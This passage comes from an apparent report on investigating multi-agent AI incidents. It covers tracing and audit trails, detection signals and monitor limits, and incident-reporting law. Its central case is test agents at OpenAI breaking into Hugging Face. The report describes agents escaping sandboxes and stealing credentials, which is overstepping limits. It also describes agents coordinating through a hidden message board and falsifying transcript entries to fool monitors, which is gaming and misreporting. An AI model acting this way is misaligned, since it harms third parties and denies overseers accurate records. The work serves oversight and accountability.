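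Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces, because most requests are alike. If a company keeps a random 1%, the chance of having the traces of both the agent that wrote a file and the agent that read it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Such a sample is enough to find out why a website is slow, but engineers will almost never be able to use it to explain a rare clash between two agents.

### Ordering events when clocks disagree

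Computers' clocks differ, and records can arrive late. For example, if a buyer's clock is three minutes slow, its agent might read a listing that the supplier published at 9:00, place an order at 9:01 and log the order at 8:58. When the records are sorted by time, the order comes before the listing, so the listing appears not to have influenced it.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that needs no clocks. Event A "happened before" event B in any of these cases:

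- A and B are steps of the same process, and A came first.
- A is the sending of a message, and B is its receipt.
- A happened before some other event that happened before B.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded steps and messages. For example, when two purchasing agents order gloves without seeing each other's orders, the two orders are concurrent.

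Lamport also gave a way to number events. Each agent counts its own steps and attaches the current count to every message. When an agent receives a message, it sets its count to one more than the larger of its own count and the attached count. For example, if an agent at step 4 receives a message sent at step 9, it numbers the receipt as step 10. An event that happened before another therefore always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that one event happened before the other.

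Writing and reading a shared file can count as sending and receiving a message if the log shows which version the agent read. The resulting order of events shows only what could have influenced an agent. For example, a purchasing agent might have read both an incorrect listing and a news report about a glove shortage. An investigator might have to rerun the agent with a corrected listing to see which one influenced it.

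### The stock figure in the logs

Three entries from Monday's logs might look like this:

| Local time | Agent | Instruction | Read | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Supplier's stock agent | Warehouse manager: publish the number on the form | Monday's form, "1,200" | Listing, version 58, shows 1,200 boxes |
| 8:58 | First buyer's purchasing agent 7 | Purchasing manager: double the order if stock is below 2,000 | Listing, version 58 | Order 311, for 200 boxes |
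| 9:40 | Marketplace's pricing agent | Sales manager: raise the price by up to 25% if demand doubles | 40 orders, including order 311, for 8,000 boxes | Price rises from $8 to $10 |

The full log would contain 39 more entries like the one for order 311. The version number proves that the order came after the listing, even though the clock times suggest otherwise. The order number connects the purchasing agent to the pricing agent, so an investigator can trace the price back to the warehouse's form. The logs can't show that the warehouse had counted cartons, because no agent had that information. Someone would have to compare the form with the stock on the shelves to find out.

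Now suppose that nobody logs reads, or that the companies log them but use different numbers and names for the same orders and listings:

| Question | Without reads | Without matching identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents doubled their orders? | Known | Known to each buyer for its own agents |
| Why did they double them? | Unknown, since a real rise in demand would look the same | They saw a figure of 1,200, but the source is uncertain |
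| Why did the price rise? | A guess, from the surge in orders just before | Demand doubled, but not clear which agents were behind it |
| Where did the wrong figure come from? | Unknown | The supplier's log shows it, if someone thinks to ask the supplier |

When the buyer's and the marketplace's logs use different identifiers, order times and sizes do little to help match their entries. The first buyer's 20 agents all ordered 200 boxes that morning, so there are 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) ways to pair the buyer's entries with the marketplace's. The pairing does not affect the bill, because the orders were identical, but it would matter if one agent had been acting on a forged instruction and the buyer wanted to cancel only that agent's order.

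### What current standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common vocabulary for traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the conversation and the data source. Recording the agent's instructions and messages is "opt-in", so a company that keeps the default settings may know that an agent sent a message but not what was in it. The data source field identifies a database but does not record its contents at the time.

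OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions added records of tool connections, document retrieval and whole workflows. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and that in late August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Two companies that both follow OpenTelemetry may therefore use different versions of the conventions.

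Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for communication between agents, is more useful across company boundaries. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, version 1.0 standardises tasks, the messages about them, their outputs and a card that describes each agent. Each task has an identifier, a history and a second identifier for the conversation it belongs to. Both companies can log these identifiers, which solves the problem of matching order numbers.

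But an A2A task covers only what the agents exchange. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in an earlier version, set the goal of letting agents cooperate without access to one another's internal state. That protects trade secrets, but it also means that neither company's log shows what the other's agent had read. An extension by the firm Aion sends trace identifiers with A2A requests, but the receiving agent does not send its own trace data back, so an investigator has to ask that agent's operator for it. None of this would have helped with the gloves, because the buyers' agents only read the listing from the supplier's agent and never wrote to it.

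Neither OpenTelemetry nor A2A establishes who is behind an agent. A company can set OpenTelemetry's agent identifier to whatever it chooses, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that an A2A card without a digital signature proves little. Reid and colleagues say that other safeguards depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including standards for agent identity. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording an agent's identity, the credentials it used for each tool and the full chain of delegation behind it.

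An identifier that worked across companies would be somewhat like a car's number plate. A website could record it without learning the owner's name, and an investigator could later use it to find the operator. It would have to be hard to forge and different for each run, because investigators couldn't use it to tell apart 20 agents that shared it. Even then, it would show only which agent acted and for whom, and agents that read public pages anonymously would leave no identifier.

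### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US stock market has had to link records across thousands of firms that do not trust one another. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators had to assemble data from many separate sources. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took almost five months to determine the causes, and Commissioner Crenshaw wrote in *Declawing The CAT* in 2025 that it still did not know who had been harmed. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

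The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the consolidated audit trail links orders across firms that each keep their own order numbers. Suppose a broker receives order 17 and sends it to a second broker, which calls it order 902 and sends it to an exchange, which calls it order 5500. Each firm reports its part, and the central database matches the numbers in a "daisy chain" and gives the whole chain one new identifier. This works only if neighbouring records share details. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and regulators receive corrected and linked data five trading days after that.

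The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the order. The SEC had expected about 58 billion records each trading day, but the system recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget, after cuts to processing and storage, is about $156 million, or only about a dollar per million events at 2024 volume.

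The industry objected to the cost and to the surveillance. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Seizes Opportunity to Gut SEC Trading Surveillance* (2024) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities sued and called the system "Orwellian". Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an appeals court found the SEC's method of sharing the costs arbitrary and struck it down, but did not strike down the database.

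The SEC also stopped collecting investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a code in the database to link one customer's trades, but they must ask the broker for the customer's name. This extra step slows an investigation, but Crenshaw's comparison to "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime" seems too strong, since the broker still has the name.

The dispute over who should run the database continues. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of it and fund it with money from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would extend certain rules on synchronising clocks to the exchanges for the first time.

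A similar system for agents would be harder to build. A stock order has a few standard fields, while agents exchange free text and use thousands of different tools. Brokers also need permission to trade, so the SEC knows who has to report, but nobody has a list of all the companies that run agents. The audit trail records what firms did with orders, but not what their trading programs had read. It covers shares and options but not futures, so even today it would not contain the E-mini sale of May 2010. The daisy chain would transfer best. It lets companies keep their own numbers as long as each also records the number its neighbour used.

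### Volume, secrets and missing messages

The storage needed to log agents depends heavily on how companies do it. At each step, an agent's input usually includes everything from the steps before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and a run has 500 steps, saving the whole input each time means storing about 125 million tokens. Saving only the additions means storing 500,000, and an investigator can rebuild the full inputs from them if the log also records anything the harness deleted or shortened. Pustozerova and colleagues want to preserve the full input because harmful text may disappear from it before anyone looks.

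For files and web pages, a company can store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. A buyer and a supplier could then confirm that they mean the same version of a listing by exchanging only fingerprints. Someone still has to keep a copy of the listing, because its contents can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

Logs of instructions and reasoning can also expose trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a competitor's system to force the competitor to reveal secrets in its incident report. When sellers' prices match suspiciously, the sellers should not see one another's logs, because a cartel would want to exchange exactly that information. A neutral party would have to compare them. Personal data raises a related problem, since European privacy law requires companies to collect no more than they need, and nobody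 knows in advance which customer's message will be needed to explain an incident. The audit trail, which identifies customers by code, is a reasonable model. Companies could share the codes and keep the names themselves.

Agents can interact without exchanging messages. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents harmed one another by using up the queue's capacity. An agent's own log would show that many requests were refused but not whose requests had crowded them out, and only the queue could have a record of all 2.4 million requests. Operators of queues, marketplaces and code repositories therefore hold evidence that no agent's owner can replace. Operators can lose this evidence, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its package repository and erased the agents' early messages. Agents may also alter records they can access, so at least one copy has to be kept where they can't access it.

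### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act has three provisions on logs, all for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require its provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the provisions do not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to identify which agent gave an instruction.

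EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Six months may also be too short, because an attacker can plant harmful material in an agent's memory a little at a time, long before it has any effect. Many companies keep records for less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. A company with a 30-day limit would have deleted its record of the first note at OpenAI, from 12 May, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

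Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when the use is riskier or an investigation begins. This is a sensible compromise for a single agent, but when several companies' agents are involved, the company that notices the harm can extend only its own storage period. The glove buyers might complain to the marketplace within a week, while the supplier, whose log contains the wrong figure, keeps deleting its records on schedule because nobody has told it about the problem.

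## Detecting and investigating an incident

Good records help only if someone recognises what they show. OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' message board about eight weeks before the company realised that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Eight weeks of signals

The table combines the chronology in OpenAI's technical report with two press accounts of Hugging Face's side: Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

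| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | How they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Apparently as one agent misbehaving |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then OpenAI's on-call staff | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to the ExploitGym test | As no reason to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems and incident responders | The package repository failing under heavy use, and an administrator account that nobody had authorised | As a break-in to one piece of software |
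| 7 July | OpenAI | A rebuilt repository | As safe enough to restart the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, in a public statement | "Tens of thousands of automated actions" on its systems | As an attack, which it had reported to the FBI |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's statement | As a possible risk to its own data, so it contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI | Unusual use of permissions connected with the repository | As unexpected model behaviour, with no link to Hugging Face |
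| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen logins and the same outside account in both investigations | As one event |

The staff who handled the alert of 27 June came closest to understanding the incident. They worked out that a group of agents was using the repository as a message board. But they had to decide whether to stop the test, and they let it continue. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response still did not know about the board when the repository failed a week later.

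The July repair therefore treated the incident as a break-in rather than a problem with a group of agents. Engineers withdrew the shared login and blocked the routes that agents had used, but the new agents still had impossible tasks and a shared place to write. One of them reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest transcript in the main set that Wijk and colleagues read.

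None of OpenAI's automatic alerts measured anything about a group of agents. A network scan or an odd use of permissions points to a machine or an account, and a single agent could have caused either. Hugging Face could see far more of the attack and later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but OpenAI had the records that explained those actions.

Even after the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys.

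### The AI Security Institute's late alert

AISI was much faster once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found its malicious code change on a public project. AISI ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

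But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so for about three days nobody at AISI knew what the agents were doing. AISI admits that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had built nothing to monitor the test as it ran.

AISI detected the problem late but responded well, while OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. So a better detector would have helped AISI more than OpenAI.

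OpenAI has since changed both its monitors and its rules for responding to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The company is also writing escalation triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

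### Group-level signals

A group-level signal is a measurement across many runs that can't be made from a single transcript. The simplest is the number of runs that touch the same new object. One agent that creates an odd folder is probably exploring, but dozens of agents posted on OpenAI's main message board within hours, which this count would show.

Another signal is that agents suddenly start acting alike, as when they rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. Nearly all of the 1.2 million message entries also began with the same two letters, which a program could have detected without interpreting the text.

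A third thing to monitor is the network of contacts between runs. A monitor can link two runs whenever one reads something the other wrote. Among 1,000 runs with an average of half a link each, placed at random, the largest connected group will usually have fewer than 30 members. With an average of one and a half links each, it will have about 580. Measuring the largest group would reveal this change, which a monitor that only counts links could miss because their number has only tripled. In a test of isolated agents, every group should have exactly one member.

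Bursts of shared resource use are the easiest signal to see because they often break something, as in the outage of 4 July. The part of the repository that held the main board eventually contained about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a small sample that less than 5% of the non-message entries came from ordinary use. Someone who asked what the entries were for would have found out quickly.

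### False alarms at 50,000 runs a day

Suppose a company has 50,000 runs a day, and 10 of them do something harmful. Its monitor reads one transcript at a time, catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Each day, it raises about 58 alerts, of which 8 (14%) are genuine. Checking them at half an hour each takes about 29 hours of work. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking would take about 254 hours a day, and fewer than 2% of the alerts would be genuine.

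A group-level signal can do better because isolated oddities don't trigger it. Suppose there are 1,000 shared places where runs have no reason to write, and 500 harmless runs a day each write in one of them. If the runs choose at random, each place gets an average of 0.5 runs a day. The middle column shows how often at least one place would reach the threshold by chance. The last column adds one accident a month that affects many runs at once, such as a broken download that sends 300 runs to the same place.

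| Runs in one place that trigger an alert | False alarms if runs are independent | With one shared cause a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 a day | 14 a day |
| 5 | One in 6 days | One in 5 days |
| 6 | One in 70 days | One in 21 days |
| 8 | One in 44 years | One in 30 days |

OpenAI's message board would have crossed any of these thresholds on its first evening. The July notes would have triggered an alert too, and the threshold needed to catch them would produce perhaps one false alarm a month, which a company can easily handle.

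The last column also shows the limit of raising the threshold. A higher threshold removes coincidences, but 300 runs with the same broken download will exceed any threshold low enough to be useful. A better way to exclude such cases is to check whether the runs read one another's traces. Runs that fail to download a file leave similar traces in one place, but they have no reason to read each other's.

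### Why weak evidence does not simply multiply

Faint hints from thousands of transcripts can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose the chance that a group is coordinating is 1 in 1,000 before anyone looks. Ten transcripts then each contain the word "teammate", which is twice as likely to appear if the agents are coordinating. Ten independent hints of this strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance of coordination to about 51%.

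But all ten agents may have taken the word from the same instructions. In that case, the other nine transcripts add no evidence beyond the first, and the chance is only about 0.2%. The same ten transcripts can therefore justify an emergency response or almost no concern, depending on why they are alike.

Statisticians have a formula for intermediate cases. If n measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as informative as that of this many independent ones:

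effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Runs of agents built on one model with one set of instructions are bound to be correlated, so a company can't make weak evidence strong just by collecting more runs. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, 100 runs provide about as much evidence as 9 independent runs, and 50,000 runs provide about as much as 10.

Timing helps to separate the explanations. The agents on OpenAI's board had shared a model from the start, so the model alone cannot explain why most of them turned to Hugging Face on one morning. Something new must have reached them, in this case a message. But a sudden change can also have a mundane cause. When a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, an outside process had probably ended their runs, though the stop could have looked like a planned retreat.

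### How well monitors work

OpenAI tested its newer safeguards on records of the incident and concluded that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A separate system, in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

These results are encouraging, but they overstate the monitors' performance because OpenAI built or adjusted some of them after it knew what had happened. An alert also doesn't guarantee a response. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and in October reported "a number of novel vulnerabilities". A similar exercise at Anthropic in March found several.

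The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also tested AI monitors, though after the event. Wijk and colleagues had a model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. An early search for deception missed all the falsified transcript entries. A later search for tampering found many of them but missed those by PHASEONE10841, the founder of the message board. A search for other communication channels missed one that a search for deleted messages found.

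False alarms were also a problem. A simple text search found 351 messages that seemed to report on the scorer after an agent had finished, but the investigators expect that most were not such reports. Their results also depended on the definition they used. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts under a narrow definition, while earlier estimates under a looser one were around 50%.

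Most of these searches covered one transcript at a time. They show that a model can find a behaviour fairly often when given a description of it, but they provide little evidence of whether the model would notice a group of agents doing something nobody had described.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research began as a two-day visit by three people. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 for each of their 1,300 transcripts.

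The extra visits changed the findings, mainly because the investigators got better data. At first they had about 80 transcripts, then about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection made it hard to tell how typical the attackers were, and OpenAI later calculated that it covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for the message board. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of the record.

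To check whether anything was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely agent for another six, leaving one unmatched. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had one or no unmatched messages just 4% of the time. The test is convincing and takes little work, and any investigator with a shared channel and a set of transcripts could copy it.

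### Missing times and altered records

The investigators needed to know when each action happened to establish which agent had influenced which, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the other times from those. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at action 40 and 10:10 at action 60, they placed action 50 at 10:05.

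The method was tested by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without them. The method is accurate enough to show that agents joined the attack after a certain message, but perhaps not which of two agents had an idea first.

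Other parts of the record were missing. The computers running the agents sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased an estimated 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the repository. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, so some of the lost messages may still exist.

Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they think major changes are unlikely.

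OpenAI and the investigators seem to disagree about the transcripts. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. But the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues contained entries that showed one command when another had run. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors receive a different record. The agents' preparations for these small tests were visible in the same transcripts, but a monitor that treats each entry as accurate could still be fooled. This is a good reason to follow METR's advice to protect monitoring tools like any other critical security system.

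### An investigator that had taken part

Nobody could have read all this material. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens each, and a person can read 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them once would take 130,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check.

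The main problem was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

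The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught no agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also considered that reading about colluding agents might make the analysis agents more likely to do the same.

This is a correlated failure in the investigation itself. If a model accepts an excuse for attacking a server, another copy may accept the same excuse when it writes the report. A second model from another developer, working on a sample of the same transcripts, would at least show where the two models disagree. However, the company may be reluctant to let an outside model read its confidential data.

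### Finding the agent and the step

Researchers have also tested whether AI can find the cause of a failure in a much smaller group of agents. The best-known benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people have marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

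The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones can probably do better. The step is harder to identify because a team may have only a handful of agents but take dozens of steps, and an early error often looks harmless until much later.

A high score would still not show that a model can explain an interaction failure. In the earlier example, one coding agent renamed a function while another used its old name. Correcting either agent's work would have saved the program, so under the benchmark's rule the blame falls on whichever acted first, though neither made a mistake. In the attack on Hugging Face, the rule could fail to identify any agent as responsible. Hundreds of agents took part, and correcting one would often have changed nothing because another could have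 taken the same step.

The method is more useful for a team with one task and a clear chain of work. In a larger group, an investigator would do better to look for a link between agents or a shared resource to remove than for an agent to blame.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Once investigators have found the decisive step, they still need to establish why the agent took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on what it calls model forensics, points out that a model may do something bad for a benign reason. If an agent got round a filter by accident, the remedy is a better filter, but an agent that did so on purpose will probably get round the better one too.

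METR published a proposal for answering such questions on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of its inquiry with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 cases, across four companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, so it matters which incidents are chosen for investigation.

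The Decoder describes two sets of questions. The first concerns what happened: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second concerns whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

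The inquiry at OpenAI had only part of the access that METR asks for:

| What METR asks for | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate events | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
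| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Ideally, new training runs that leave out parts of the data | None |

The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies worked. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first notes in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The inquiry therefore provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of which staff noticed what, or why they let the tests continue.

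OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praise OpenAI's openness, and few companies have shown outsiders so much about their own incidents. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal nevertheless asked the company about restrictions on the investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

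Outside investigators' need for a company's permission also limits their work, though less visibly. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR has since begun to investigate incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and access there is also voluntary. Air-crash investigators don't need an airline's permission, so they can write a harsh report without risking future access.

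## Who reports to whom, and what the report says

OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in, and it announced the attack although California did not require it to. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state agency that receives AI incident reports, told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

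### Duties in December 2026

The EU and California now require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and New York will do so from January. The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems is written into law but has little practical effect.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | In force |
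| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually a national authority | 2 to 15 days | Largely without effect until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

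Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But lawmakers postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably applies to almost nothing yet. Once it does apply, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

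In California, the 15-day deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then warn whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police (text of the law, published by Counsel Stack). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California and New York, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

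The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 do not appear to include incident reporting. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the approach the companies' executives endorsed there as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. The deadlines announced since then concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. California's SB 53 allows a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least about as strict and the state has approved it. If the White House commitments contain no reporting standard, developers cannot use them for this purpose.

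The state laws place duties only on developers. Hugging Face did not have to report the attack under SB 53, and a shop whose pricing agent overcharged its customers would not have to report that either. Anyone may use California's confidential reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the agency is not required to review reports from anyone but developers.

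The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, under SB 53, or knows that its model was involved, under the Code. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, so the Code's deadline would have started only then. If a company never compares its agents' transcripts, the deadline may never start.

### What a report has to contain

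California's form requires four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report can leave open, including how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and whether any harm is continuing. A report on a group of agents can leave out even more, because the form has no field for the number of agents, the channel between them or the other organisations involved. OpenAI could have described the July attack as "AI agents under test broke into another company's servers". That description would have been short, plain and true, but it would have left out the message board.

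The EU's Code requires more, including an analysis of the cause. After the first report, the provider sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits group incidents, which take a while to understand. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first public notice, and an account limited to what it knew on the first day would have missed most of what mattered.

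California keeps the reports out of its public records. From 2027 the agency will publish an anonymised summary once a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That conclusion seems right, because an incident report has only four fields and the best-known incident of the year did not meet the reporting threshold.

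### Testing, internal use and the EU's research exemption

The main incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. SB 53 does not generally exempt internal use, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models. The Hugging Face attack was not reportable because it did not meet the law's definition of an incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law did not cover the break-ins by agents at Anthropic and Meta either.

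Both the state and OpenAI now want to change this. In September Governor Newsom asked his agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had already asked for amendments in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as wanting the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the notes that agents left one another in May, since those stayed inside OpenAI, and a duty to monitor would not by itself require companies to report what they find.

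In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model still under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

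The official's reading fits the exemption's purpose, which is to protect research and not damage to uninvolved companies, better than it fits the wording. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it is unclear how a rule about models on the market could apply to it. The Act does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but OpenAI had planned an isolated test, and a court would have to decide whether the escape made it a real-world one.

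The Commission may find it easier to rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that come from developing them, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out. OpenAI could then be at fault for a poor risk assessment before the test, wherever the agents later went. Article 55 would also help with groups of agents that stay inside a company, since the official's reading exempts a group of any size until it interacts with something outside.

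### California's lawsuit and the Commission's inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements about safety, and under public nuisance law. As the article describes them, neither claim is about a failure to report.

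The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The size of the penalties could therefore depend heavily on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. If each of the roughly 17,600 automated actions at Hugging Face were one, it would be $44 million per defendant for that attack alone.

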